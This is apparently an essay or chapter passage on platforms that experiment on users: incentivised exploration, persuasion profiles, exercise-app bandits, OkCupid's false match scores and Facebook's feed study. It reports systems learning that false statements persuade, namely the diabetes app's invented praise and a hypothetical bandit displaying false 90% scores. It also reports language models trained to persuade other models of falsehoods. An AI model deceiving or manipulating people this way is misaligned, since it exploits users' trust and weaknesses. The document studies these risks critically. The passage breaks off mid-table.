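Whether such advice is deceptive depends on what users take it to mean. If "try B" means "as far as we know, B is the better choice for you", then at the two-thirds limit it is false 40% of the time, and the platform knows which times. If users know the rule, it means "either A is bad or we would like you to test B", which is always true. These users correctly believe that there is a 40% chance that A is good, and they still have no reason to refuse. The platform hides from them whether A is good but doesn't give them a false belief. Backing up the recommendation with an invented rating would give them one, as OkCupid's false match scores did.

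Mansour and colleagues regard the arrangement as fair to users because nobody's expected payoff is lower than if they had ignored the platform. This guarantee holds, but it is weak. It averages over the occasions when the advice helps and those when it hurts, even though the platform can tell them apart. It also compares following the advice only with getting no advice. At the limit, the second user expects 0.5 whether or not they follow the advice, but would expect 0.7 if the platform told them what A was worth. All the value of the platform's knowledge goes to later users. The platform could share some of that value with the second user by recommending B on only a third of the occasions when A is good, which would raise that user's expected payoff to 0.6.

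The system appears to recommend the best option for each user, but its actual objective is to maximise the average payoff of all users. The method guarantees that each user does best to follow the advice, given what they know, even if the planner has a different objective. Mansour and colleagues mention a vendor that favours expensive products, and a planner that wants to identify the worst options so that it can later remove them by legislation. In the second case, their method would get users to explore the worst options in detail.

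The defence is weakest if users don't know the rule, and few platforms publish one. If users follow every recommendation without question, the platform doesn't have to keep to two thirds. It could send every second user to B, leaving them with 0.4 instead of the 0.5 they would get by ignoring the recommendation. Che and Hörner consider a population that includes some of these naive users. With no research or fans to start the learning, total welfare is highest if the platform recommends a new product to everybody at first. Sceptical users ignore the recommendation, so the people who trust the platform most do the early exploring.

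A platform that wants to defend such advice as honest should therefore be able to publish its rule and still have people follow it. Medical trials come closer to this standard than most platforms do, because patients must give informed consent. As Mansour and colleagues understand the regulations, researchers don't have to reveal a trial's results while it is still running, and are advised not to because the results could bias patients and doctors.

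### Do people behave this way?

The theory makes strong assumptions about users. They must know the rule, the probabilities and (in the basic model) their place in line, and work out what a recommendation implies. They must care only about their expected payoff, not about risk or being singled out as a test case. At the two-thirds limit, they must also follow advice when they have nothing to gain from it, although a platform can avoid this by stopping slightly short of the limit.

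Users must also trust the platform to keep to its rule. Once the platform knows that A is good and many users are still to come, it has an incentive to send the next user to B every time, rather than two times in three. If users suspect this, they learn nothing from the recommendation and choose A. The platform therefore benefits from being unable to break its rule. Che and Hörner suggest that it can build a reputation by recommending only a few titles. They also mention the music service Pandora, which was limited in how many songs it could recommend because its experts took about 20 minutes to classify each one.

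Secrecy may be just as hard to maintain. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, point out that drivers hear traffic reports and diners hear from friends. In one of their examples, option A's payoff lies anywhere between 0 and 1, option B has a 40% chance of paying 1 and otherwise pays 0, and each user has a 50% chance of privately learning all past results. If A paid more than 0.4, B's expected payoff, an informed user will refuse to try B. The platform can't tell who is informed, so it can't recommend B in a way that every user would accept. Chakarov and colleagues show that a platform can still learn in this example if it chooses what information to send and assumes only that users avoid options they know to be inferior, but that no policy works in some other cases.

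Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, doubt that people will obey a bare recommendation, and propose showing them real reviews instead. The platform decides in advance whose reviews each user will see, so it can't pick reviews that favour one option. It splits early users into groups that see only their own group's reviews. Some groups happen to get bad results from A and try B, and later users see the results from many groups. With several layers of groups, the platform learns at about the same rate as the best bandit algorithms. The design needs noisy results. In the two-option example, where results aren't noisy, every group would find that A was worth 1 and stay with it. The support for this design comes from proofs and a small numerical study, not from tests with people.

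A platform can also stop learning when users follow its advice too readily. In Komiyama and Noda's *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021), the platform has data on traffic jams, local drivers know which roads are dangerous, and the platform learns about the roads by seeing when drivers reject its advice. Once its advice is fairly good, drivers follow it blindly, and the platform learns almost nothing from their choices. It learns more if, instead of always recommending one of two routes, it can also send a third message saying that it is "on the fence" between them. In one simulation, adding this message reduced the total loss by 99% without sacrificing any driver's interests.

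People may also need less persuasion than the theory assumes. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which people explore uncertain options for their own long-term benefit. It models a user who rejects a recommended item only if it is clearly worse than another. The system can easily get such a user to try new options, but it learns little from an acceptance about whether they liked the item. To reduce its chance of picking the wrong item from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, it can need about a hundred times as many recommendations, compared with only about twice as many if it could see the user's payoffs. The experiments apply better to people who will use a platform many times than to the one-time visitors in Kremer and colleagues' model, who get no later benefit from exploring.

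There is little evidence on whether people accept exploration for other users' sake. In Kim's experiment, people interacted with more of the random films when a label identified them. Choosing a film has low stakes, and the label didn't ask anyone to give up a better option for strangers. Still, the result is a reason to try asking openly before relying on secrecy.

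## Testing which kind of appeal works on a person

A system can also keep its recommendation the same and change the reason it gives. An online bookshop can present a novel as a critic's choice, as a bestseller or as almost sold out. All of these may be true, but one customer will respond to the critic and another to the sales figures. Kaptein and Eckles (2010), in *Selecting Effective Means to Any End*, use the term "persuasion profile" for a set of estimates of how well each kind of appeal works on one person.

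Researchers often use the kinds of appeal that the psychologist Robert Cialdini described, such as authority (experts recommend it), consensus (other people do it) and scarcity (it may soon be gone). *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) cites earlier findings that appeals to authority increase compliance on average but can reduce it for up to 35% of people.

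*Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) describes how a system can build a profile from a questionnaire or from people's behaviour. If it uses behaviour, every test of an appeal is also an attempt to persuade. The system then has to decide how often to send an appeal other than the one predicted to work best.

### Updating the profile

Kaptein and van Halteren built a profiling system for a commercial service that helps people be more active. Customers wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. They got an email reminder after three days without an upload, and another after six. The system could send the plain reminder or add a sentence or two that appealed to authority, consensus or scarcity.

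For each appeal, the system starts with an estimated success rate $\mu$ and a number $M$, which sets how many emails' worth of evidence that estimate counts for. If a user has since received $n$ emails with the appeal and responded to $k$ of them, the new estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k + M\mu}{n + M}.$$

This is a weighted average of the starting estimate and the user's own record. The starting estimates were 52% for authority, 50% for consensus, 47% for scarcity and 39% for the plain reminder. The researchers treated them as very uncertain, which makes $M$ about 1.5. One ignored email therefore lowers the authority estimate from 52% to 31%, and one success raises it to 71%.

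Suppose a user has responded to five of ten emails that appealed to authority and ignored the only one that appealed to consensus. The estimates are now 50% and 30%. If the system always sends the appeal with the highest estimate, it can get stuck on authority, like the shop that stopped featuring product 3, and never update the estimate for consensus. That estimate depends heavily on one email. Even if consensus worked on this user 70% of the time, there would be a 30% chance of them ignoring that email. *StreamingBandit* (Kaptein and Kruijswijk, 2016), which presents software for building such systems, warns against ignoring this kind of uncertainty.

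Kaptein and van Halteren treated the choice as a bandit problem and used Thompson sampling. The system draws a plausible success rate for each appeal from a beta distribution,

$$\text{Beta}\big(k + M\mu,\; n - k + M(1-\mu)\big),$$

and sends the appeal with the highest draw. With only authority and consensus to choose from, it would send this user the consensus appeal about 24% of the time. By its own estimates, each of those emails lowers the chance of an upload by 20 percentage points. If one succeeds, the consensus estimate rises to 50%, level with authority, and the system will test it more often. If it fails, the estimate drops to 21% and the tests become rarer.

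### Did the profiles help?

From January to July 2011, Kaptein and van Halteren randomly assigned the service's new users to four groups. They analysed the 1,129 users who received at least three reminders. A reminder counted as a success if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it, and a user counted as a dropout after 30 days without an upload.

| Group | Successful reminders | Dropouts |
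|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Authority, the favourite in a pretest | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Message chosen at random | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Message chosen from the profile | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The plain reminder had the highest raw success rate. The evidence for profiles comes from a statistical model of how quickly reminders lost their effect. Profile-based reminders lost their effect more slowly than the plain reminder (p = 0.017) or the authority appeal (p = 0.006), but not significantly more slowly than randomly chosen ones (p = 0.13). Dropout did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.15).

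The trial gives some reason to vary reminders, but it doesn't show that learning about each person improved on random variety. The system had little to learn from, since users received about nine reminders on average, or just over two for each of the four kinds of message. Its starting estimates of success were also too high, since only about a quarter of reminders worked. Appeals it hadn't yet tried on someone therefore tended to look better than those it had, which would have made its early choices closer to random.

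Results from online shops are more favourable. *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting* (Kaptein, 2011) reported higher revenue with profiles than with a system that didn't adapt. *Automated adaptive selling* (Kaptein, McFarland and Parvinen) found that adaptive messages worked better in three field studies.

Hauser, Urban and colleagues applied the idea to a whole website, which changed its style to suit how each visitor prefers to take in information. Their method explicitly balances learning against immediate sales. Using data from 835 people and an experimental site for the British telecoms company BT, they calculated that perfect knowledge of visitors' styles would raise purchase intentions by 21%. Learning the styles from visitors' behaviour would raise intentions nearly as much, by almost 20%. These figures are for intentions, though, and people don't always buy what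 they say they will.

### Prompts to exercise

Phone apps that encourage exercise face the same choice between the message that looks best and one that would teach them more. Yom-Tov and colleagues (2017), in *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes*, tested one for 26 weeks with 27 inactive patients who had type 2 diabetes. Each patient agreed a weekly exercise target with a doctor, and a phone app recorded walks of ten minutes or more. Seven patients got the same reminder every week. For the other 20, the system chose each day between four options:

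- a warning that the patient needed to exercise to reach their goal
- praise for keeping to the plan
- praise for exercising more than the average person in their group
- no message.

For three months, the system followed a fixed rule with a large random element, and then an algorithm took over. Every day it used all the data so far to predict how each option would change each patient's activity, and it gave options with better predicted results a higher probability. The researchers kept every option's probability above 10%, so patients got something other than the option that looked best on at least 30% of days.

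Activity rose over time under the algorithm but fell slightly under the fixed rule and in the weekly-reminder group. The size of the gain is hard to judge because the paper's table gives it in minutes, but its text describes it as a share of the target. Patients who got the daily messages also had a larger fall in blood sugar, and 80% of them said the messages helped them exercise more often, compared with none in the weekly group.

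The trial can't show how much of this came from learning. The weekly group got fewer messages and no variety, and had only seven members. The algorithm always came after the fixed rule, so a change of season could explain part of the difference. Doctors were free to change patients' medication and diet, which could affect blood sugar. The email trial's random group was a better comparison, and learning had a small and uncertain advantage over it.

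Yom-Tov and colleagues also let the system send untrue messages. There were no groups of patients, so praise for beating the group average was always invented, and a patient who had already met the weekly goal could get the warning. The researchers explain that they left the choice of messages unrestricted so that the algorithm could learn. The invented comparison was followed by the largest increase in activity the next day, so the system learned, in part, that a false statement works.

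### HeartSteps and its limits on probabilities

HeartSteps is a phone app that can suggest a short walk at five times of day. In its first trial, V1, 37 inactive adults used it for 42 days. At each of these times, the app sent a suggestion with a fixed probability of 30%, unless the person was unavailable, for example because they were already walking. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) used the results to design a learning algorithm for V2, a 90-day trial for people with mildly raised blood pressure.

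In V1, suggestions had less effect on walking the longer people stayed in the study. People who had recently received many suggestions also seemed to respond less and to walk less later. An algorithm that optimized only for the next half hour could therefore send too many. To account for this, V2 tracks a "dosage" for each user, which rises by 1 after a suggestion and shrinks by 5% at each decision time. A suggestion's contribution halves in just under three days.

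Every night, the algorithm updates its beliefs about two quantities. One is $b$, the amount a suggestion adds to walking in the next 30 minutes. The other is $\eta$, the amount of later walking it takes away by raising the dosage. The app then sends a suggestion with probability

$$\pi = \min\big\{0.8,\; \max\{0.1,\; P(b > \eta)\}\big\}.$$

The inner term, $P(b > \eta)$, is the probability that Thompson sampling would send a suggestion. Suppose the algorithm's estimate of $b$ is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, on the logarithmic scale it uses for steps. The probability of sending is then 16% if $\eta$ is 0.3. If $\eta$ is 0.6, Thompson sampling would send a suggestion only 0.6% of the time, but the lower limit raises this to 10%.

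According to Liao and colleagues, one reason for the limits is to keep the algorithm learning. A person's response can change as the novelty wears off or their routine changes, and an app that had stopped sending suggestions would have no data to show that they had started to help.

Second, the limits make the data usable after the trial. Suppose researchers later ask how much people would have walked in the half hour after each decision time if the app had always sent a suggestion. They have data only for the times when it did send one, and these times are not typical, because the app chose them. A standard correction gives more weight to a suggestion that was less likely:

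$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{A_t R_t}{\pi_t}.$$

$A_t$ is 1 if the app sent a suggestion at time $t$ and 0 if it didn't, $R_t$ measures the walking that followed, and $T$ is the number of decision times. If the probability of sending a suggestion is 10%, each suggestion counts ten times. At 1%, it would count a hundred times, so one unusually long walk could determine the result. At 0%, there would be no suggestions to weight. Estimating what happens without a suggestion requires the upper limit on the probability for the same reason.

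Random choice also helps researchers check whether the algorithm learned anything about individuals. Step counts are noisy, so an algorithm may treat two people differently by chance. *Did we personalize?* (2023) uses resampling to check for this.

These benefits come with small harms to the participant. If the algorithm predicts with certainty that a suggestion would do more harm than good at all five times in a day, the participant still has a 41% chance of getting at least one. If it predicts with certainty that all five would help, it still withholds one on average. Over 90 such days, the participant would get an average of 45 unwanted suggestions in the first case or miss 90 helpful ones in the second. A single unwanted suggestion is a minor nuisance, but it also adds to the dosage, which makes the next suggestion less effective.

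Continued learning can benefit the same participant, but the later analysis mostly helps researchers and future users. For example, V1 participants got random suggestions for six weeks, and their data gave the V2 algorithm its starting estimates, so it had to learn less from its own users.

These trials have safeguards that commercial persuasion systems often lack. In V2, the app doesn't send a suggestion if the person seems to be driving. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for a year-long HeartSteps trial, describes ethics board approval, a consent procedure and payment for participants. Researchers also have a practical reason to limit experimentation. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that HeartSteps "cannot explore arbitrarily", because too many prompts become a burden and people get used to them or stop using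 the app.

### A profile that others can use

In the exercise trials, the messages served a goal the participants shared, and what the app learned about when to suggest a walk had little use elsewhere. A persuasion profile, however, can serve any goal. Kaptein and Eckles imagine a bookshop that learns that a customer is easily swayed by experts and sells the profile to a political party. The party then sends the customer a leaflet full of endorsements from respected politicians, while a neighbour gets one saying that everyone on the street supports the party.

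A profile built in one setting is useful in another only if the differences between people carry over. Appeals to authority may work better on average for books than for politics, but someone who is more open to them than most people when buying books must also be more open to them than most people when voting. Kaptein and Eckles propose that these differences do carry over, but the email trial didn't test this, because every user started with the same estimates and the profiles were used for only one purpose.

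If profiles do carry over, they change when a trial is worth running. In the earlier example with messages A and B, a trial of B lost 5 points once and gained 3.75 on each later message. An exercise coach shouldn't run that trial on a user who will see only one more message. But if the coach's owner can sell the result to a shop that will send the same person ten messages, and the gain is similar there, the trial is worthwhile for the owner. The user gets a worse prompt to exercise and is then more easily persuaded by the shop's messages.

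Kaptein and Eckles predicted that such systems would use active learning and take actions "estimated to be non-optimal for their apparent goals". Their example is an exercise coach that sends a less effective message to make its profile of the user more accurate, because the company's business plan includes selling profiles. The apparent objective is to get the user to exercise, but the actual objective also includes the price of the profile. None of the trials above shows a company doing this to sell profiles. However, the technical part is easy, since the email system and both exercise apps regularly sent messages that they rated below the best one.

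Users are unlikely to notice this testing. Unlike a film recommender, which gains by telling users that it chose a film for them, a system that chooses appeals to suit users' weaknesses does better not to disclose this. *Means based adaptive persuasive systems* (2011) found that disclosing the intent to persuade could reduce compliance, but that letting people help choose the type of appeal could increase it. Systems may therefore be able to get some of the same benefit openly.

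Kaptein and Eckles describe a man who dislikes authority and exercises less after his digital coach keeps quoting a doctor's advice. The designers could have predicted that some users would react this way. A profile would have prevented it, so Kaptein and Eckles don't conclude that profiling is always wrong.

### Is it worse for a system to know your weaknesses?

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for a system to learn people's irrationalities than their preferences. By irrationalities they mean the ways people fail to pursue what they want. Someone may watch a video to the end because they enjoy it or because a cliffhanger holds them there, and their behaviour alone doesn't show which. A system that doesn't serve its users and knows only their preferences has to achieve its goals by offering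 them something they like. If it knows only their irrationalities, it can achieve those goals without giving them anything of value. Such a system would therefore gain the most from learning irrationalities.

They illustrate the argument with a simulated video recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day and succeeds if the user watches it to the end. Five numbers describe the user's preferences and five their irrationalities, and each video has ten matching numbers. If $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ the distance between its tricks and the user's irrationalities, the user finishes the video with probability

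$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}.$$

Finishing it is worth $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$ to the user, compared with 0 for doing something else. The tricks themselves have no value to the user.

A system that knows all ten numbers gets the user to finish about 77% of videos, but the user's average payoff is about −2.4. When a system always picks the video closest to the user's preferences, the user finishes only 46% of videos, with an average payoff of about +3. Among the systems that maximise viewing, the one that starts out knowing only the user's preferences does the least harm.

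The simulation supports only part of the argument. Preferences and irrationalities have the same effect on viewing, so knowing either helps the system equally, but the effect on the user differs. The protection is also temporary, because the systems that maximise viewing learn the missing numbers from the user's behaviour and all move towards the same −2.4.

Whether the result is positive or negative depends on an assumption about what else the user could be doing. If a perfectly matched video were worth 20 to the user instead of 10, the −2.4 would become about +5.3 and the +3 about +7.6. If it were worth more than about 27, the user would do better with the system that exploits their irrationalities, because they would finish more videos.

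Information about a user's irrationalities can also help a system that serves the user. Suppose one video, with $\Delta_R^2 = 0.02$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 1$, is worth 8 to the user but has only a 36% chance of holding their attention, so its expected value is 2.9. Another, with $\Delta_R^2 = 0.04$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.2$, is worth 6 and has a 79% chance, so its expected value is 4.7. A system with information only about the user's preferences would pick the first video. It could pick the better second one if it also had information about their irrationalities. The exercise coach whose user dislikes authority is a similar case. The danger therefore depends more on what the system maximises than on what information it has.

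The model also doesn't show that a system would seek out users' irrationalities. Gorman and Armstrong give each system its initial knowledge, and each system then greedily picks the video that the user is most likely to finish. If these systems explored, they would have no reason to prefer learning about irrationalities, because knowing a user's tastes is equally useful to them. They could have a reason if the knowledge were reused in other settings. Kaptein and Eckles point out that a person's taste in books is little help in choosing exercise goals for them, but their response to authority may matter in both settings. A company that wants to sell what it learns may therefore gain more from learning how susceptible people are to persuasion than from learning their tastes.

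### Language models

A language model can write a new argument for each conversation, so it isn't limited to a few fixed appeals. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models try to convince other models of false statements, such as that a writer who worked in Munich had worked in Paris. They gave the persuaders 11 strategies, including authority, flattery and repetition. No strategy was best for every kind of claim. The researchers then trained three models on 3,000 examples by comparing successful strategies with failed ones. Afterwards, the models used a wider range of strategies without being told to and generally persuaded more often.

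*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds on Bayesian persuasion, the theory behind the incentivised exploration schemes above. The study used one language model to try to shift another's opinion in conversations of one or several rounds. Training the persuading model by trial and error made it much more persuasive, even when the model was small, and the improvement carried over to other types of listener.

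Neither study shows a model adapting to an individual person, because the listeners were also models. Cheng and You recruited 45 people, but only to judge whether the listeners' changes of opinion were reasonable. In Ju and colleagues' study, the persuader adapted to the claim. Cheng and You measured how much information the persuader's messages revealed about the topic, not how much the persuader learned about its listener.

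Neither study shows a language model sending a message in order to learn about its listener. A model could adapt to a person by reading their earlier replies and choosing the argument most likely to work now. To explore, it would have to give up some persuasive force to find out more about them. One way to test for exploration would be to give a model the same conversation twice, telling it once that this is its last message and once that many more will follow. A model that explores should choose the more revealing but less persuasive argument more often when it can use what it learns in later messages.

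## OkCupid's false match scores

The dating site OkCupid calculates a "match percentage" for any two users from their answers to questions about their habits and beliefs. In July 2014, its co-founder Christian Rudder disclosed in a blog post, *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014), that the site had told some poorly matched pairs that they were exceptionally well matched. OkCupid's experiment required these untrue messages, whereas the exercise app for patients with diabetes sent untrue praise because its designers hadn't restricted its choice of messages.

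### Prediction or suggestion

By OkCupid's own measures, its match percentage was very good at predicting relationships. Pairs with high scores had longer conversations and were more likely to exchange contact details. But users could see the score, so they might have kept talking to a 90% match because they got on, or because the site had told them they would. OkCupid couldn't tell which from its ordinary records, because the site always displayed the score it had calculated.

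OkCupid first took pairs of users with a calculated match of 30% and told them it was 90%. These users sent more first messages, though *Does Homogamy Matter* (Wade, 2014) describes the increase as slight. More of them also exchanged four messages, the company's threshold for a real conversation. Rudder writes that this made the company worry that its algorithm was "just garbage" and that only the suggestion of a good match brought people together.

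So OkCupid also tested the opposite lie. It took pairs with calculated matches of 30%, 60% and 90%, and displayed one of those three numbers at random, so the displayed score was wrong two-thirds of the time. Live Science's *Like Facebook, OKCupid Experimented with Users* gives the chance of exchanging four messages for the extreme cases:

| Calculated match | Displayed as 30% | Displayed as 90% |
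|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

The match score appears both to predict conversations and to cause them. When OkCupid displayed the score it had calculated, the conversation rate was 10% for 30% matches and 20% for 90% matches, a gap of 10 percentage points. Raising only the displayed score from 30% to 90% added 7 points for the bad matches and 4 for the good ones. Raising only the calculated score by the same amount added 6 points when the site displayed 30% and 3 when it displayed 90%. On average, so, suggestion accounts for slightly more than half of the gap.

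These numbers are less reliable than they look. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *An Imperfect Match*, Rudder said about 500 people sent messages. If each person sent one message and the messages were spread evenly over the nine combinations of calculated and displayed scores, each combination had about 56. The difference between 10% and 17% would then be roughly six conversations against nine, which could easily be chance. Some users may have sent several messages, which would make the evidence somewhat stronger.

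Four messages are also a weak sign of compatibility. Rudder concluded that the suggestion caused people to "actually like each other", as far as the company could measure. One reader commented on the post that people give a supposed 90% match more of a chance because they trust the site. This reader had sat through two-hour dates with such matches, bored but hoping they would improve.

### A false statement that the user relied on

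A platform can mix exploratory advice with good advice without stating anything false, and an unfamiliar film or untested video might suit the user. OkCupid, however, told people something it believed to be untrue, on a matter they had come to it for help with, to see what they would do. The displayed score appeared to be there to help users judge a potential partner, but for these users its purpose was to test the company's algorithm.

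Rudder disputed that the message was against the user's interest. He argued that if the algorithm had turned out to be worse than random, the random score would have been better, and nobody could know this without running the experiment. But OkCupid didn't expect that result. In its post, it called the 30% pairs "bad matches" and said that the score worked well by every internal measure. "90% match" was also a false report of what the site had calculated from two people's answers, however well the algorithm worked.

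The losses were probably small for most people. Rudder thought the worst possible outcome was "a stale conversation". One of his interviewers, Alex Goldman, pointed out that the questions behind the score include whether anyone is ever obligated to have sex. Someone who sees a false 90% and doesn't read the individual answers can miss a disagreement about that. Rudder replied that this was one question among thousands and that the site makes no claims about anyone's safety.

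A false 30% does a different kind of harm, because it can prevent a good match from starting. OkCupid corrected the scores afterwards, but in *It's Not OK Cupid* (Zwillich and Rudder, 2014), another radio interview, Rudder said the notice went to every user who had sent a message under a test score. People who sent nothing because they saw a false 30% would have been left out, although the false score had misled them most effectively and they had the most use for the correction.

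Rudder's main defence was that a small group of users has a worse experience during a test so that the site stays good for everyone, including them once the test is over. If the algorithm didn't work, the site was misleading four million visitors a month. The same reasoning supports testing a new video on a thousand viewers. It is a good reason to test the algorithm, but it doesn't show that the test had to include a lie.

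Rudder challenged his interviewers to suggest another way. Goldman proposed asking 500 users whether they would join an unspecified experiment on their results, then explaining it afterwards. Rudder asked what that would achieve, since people who don't know what is being tested aren't really informed. He had said earlier that people act differently once they know they are being studied.

OkCupid could also have hidden the score from some pairs. It had already hidden profile text half the time and found that the text made up less than 10% of people's impression of each other. If pairs saw no score, suggestion could not explain any difference between the 30% pairs and the 90% pairs. Comparing them with pairs who saw their true score would show how much displaying it added. The test would leave out only how much a false score can influence people, which a site has little reason to measure if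 it never intends to show false scores.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

OkCupid published its post during an uproar over a Facebook experiment. In January 2012, Facebook had changed the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to test whether emotions spread through a social network. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For some users, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of the feed on a given viewing. For others, the same applied to posts with negative words. Control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random.

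The effects were tiny. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effects, of about the same size. The largest standardised effect was 0.02, and even 0.2 is considered small. The study's measure, word counts, is also an imperfect guide to how people felt.

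Facebook's experiment included more than a thousand times as many people as Rudder estimated OkCupid's did, but Facebook told them nothing false. It left some of their friends' posts out of the feed, as its ranking always did, and users could still find them on their friends' pages.

The Facebook paper said that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's Data Use Policy when they signed up. The journal's editor, Verma, later published an expression of concern that Facebook's practices may not have fully met the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the US rules on research with human subjects. *Emotional Contagion*, from the textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports that critics also objected that the study had no meaningful outside review. OkCupid's test had the same problems with consent and outside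 review. Its user agreement mentioned research and analysis, but Rudder said that the company had considered neither asking people to opt in nor consulting an ethicist.

### Do people object to the test or to the lie?

The legal scholar Michelle Meyer thinks much of the criticism of undisclosed tests is confused. Companies constantly impose untested changes on all their users without asking, and few people mind, but people protest when a company gives half its users one version and the rest another to learn which is better. Meyer (2015) calls this the "A/B illusion" and argues that running such an experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing one version on everyone based on intuition.

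Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, looked for this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first study, participants read about a hospital director who wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, some that he or she put them on posters, and some that he or she randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the appropriateness of the badges 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

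The gap appeared in most of the other situations the researchers tried, and also among health care professionals. It was about 30% smaller when patients already got one of two drugs by chance, depending on which doctor was free. In the four experiments where the researchers classified people's comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy imposed on everyone made this complaint, although nobody had asked the people affected by the policy either.

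*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a host serves a dessert with either milk or peanuts, and 30% of guests can't have milk while another 30% can't have peanuts. Each dessert is a problem for 30% of guests, but a random choice between them is a problem for 60%, even if none of them dislike experiments. The experiment should therefore be compared with the option that each person likes least. Meyer and colleagues had asked each person about only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues paired ratings from different people to imitate this comparison. In seven of the nine situations, the average rating was then 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the worse option. They argued that the other two situations, the hospital and the drugs, were unfair tests, partly because only the experiment made it clear that someone was withholding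 an available treatment.

The dispute has continued. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) maintained in the title of their reply that people object to experiments "even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare". Mažar (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, which included one close repetition of the original study and six looser ones. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) point out in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the close repetition did find the effect, and that the looser ones changed so much that their null results are hard to interpret. Some people probably do dislike experiments as such in some settings, especially medical ones, but nobody has established how widely this holds.

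People can object to OkCupid's test without inconsistency, whoever is right. Meyer and colleagues include it among the controversies that they think show the illusion, but their argument covers only tests in which neither option is objectionable or known to be worse. OkCupid's test falls outside that argument because, while few people would object if it showed all users the calculated score, nearly everyone would object if it told every badly matched pair that they were a 90% match. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise conclude that people disliked the experiment because it included lying to customers. Their earlier paper, *Critical Condition*, found that an experiment with one unacceptable option was itself unacceptable, though less so than imposing that option on everyone.

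Meyer's argument still has some force against OkCupid's critics. The site had displayed its match score for years without knowing how much of the score's success came from suggestion, and hardly anyone complained about that. Her argument supports testing the score, but the hidden-score test would have done that without showing anyone a false score.

### When an algorithm chooses the tests

The people who designed OkCupid's test decided what to test, which false scores to display and when to stop, and they could tell users about it afterwards. A learning algorithm can run experiments without anyone doing these things. JustAI's *Bandits at Fleet Scale* describes a commercial service that continuously decides which version of an email or notification to send to each person, in hundreds of campaigns for dozens of companies, and learns from every response.

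In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues argue that autonomous experimentation has its own risks, which have received too little attention, and that some common ways of reducing risk are hard to apply to it. Their conference slides apply three principles from research ethics: protecting users' autonomy, minimising the risk to them and distributing that risk fairly.

Consent, ethical review and debriefing are harder to apply to a bandit algorithm than to a single planned test. Users can't give specific consent to a test that nobody has thought of yet, and a review board has no fixed plan to approve. Telling people afterwards is difficult if the experiment never ends. The algorithm also determines who bears the risk. New users, for example, may get more than their share of exploratory messages, although nobody chose that outcome.

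Suppose a bandit algorithm chose which match score OkCupid displayed and was rewarded for each conversation that reached four messages. Going by the table, it would learn to display 90% to everyone, because this raises the rate of such conversations from 10% to 17% for bad matches and leaves it at 20% for good ones. A conversation would earn the same reward whether the score was true or false. If the designers also kept every option's probability above some minimum, as HeartSteps did so that it could keep learning, some good matches would go on seeing 30% indefinitely. Users would eventually notice that the scores meant nothing, but a reward based on this week's conversations would reflect their loss of trust only after it had happened.

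A company can prevent this by limiting what the algorithm can show users. JustAI's customers supply the candidate versions of each message, so a person can reject a false one before anyone receives it. OkCupid could similarly let the algorithm choose whether and where to display the match score, but never let it change the number.

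## The sleep reminders that increased late-night viewing

OkCupid changed its match scores to learn something, but a platform can also collect new information about its users by accident. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms promoted videos in which celebrities told late-night viewers to go to sleep. In 2026, Luo, Yao and Zhang reported that the campaign increased late-night viewing, and that the increase lasted at least eight weeks after the campaign ended. They think the main cause was what the recommender learned from people's responses to the reminders.

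### The campaign

The platform has over 400 million daily users. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends about 1.8 hours on the app. The feed ranks videos by a score that combines predictions of how long the user will watch and whether they will like or share the video. The platform weights these predictions according to its business goals.

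Twenty-eight actors, singers and other celebrities recorded sleep reminders, most under 30 seconds long, speaking to the viewer like a friend. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group. When a user in this group opened the feed between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a small constant to the reminders' scores, which made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it. The system removed the boost after the user's first reminder, so nobody got more than one reminder because of it. The control group had the ordinary feed, where a reminder could still appear if its normal score was high enough.

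The researchers analysed 100,000 users from each group. In the campaign week, 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group got a reminder.

| | Treatment group compared with control group | Estimated effect on users who got a reminder because of the boost |
|---|---|---|
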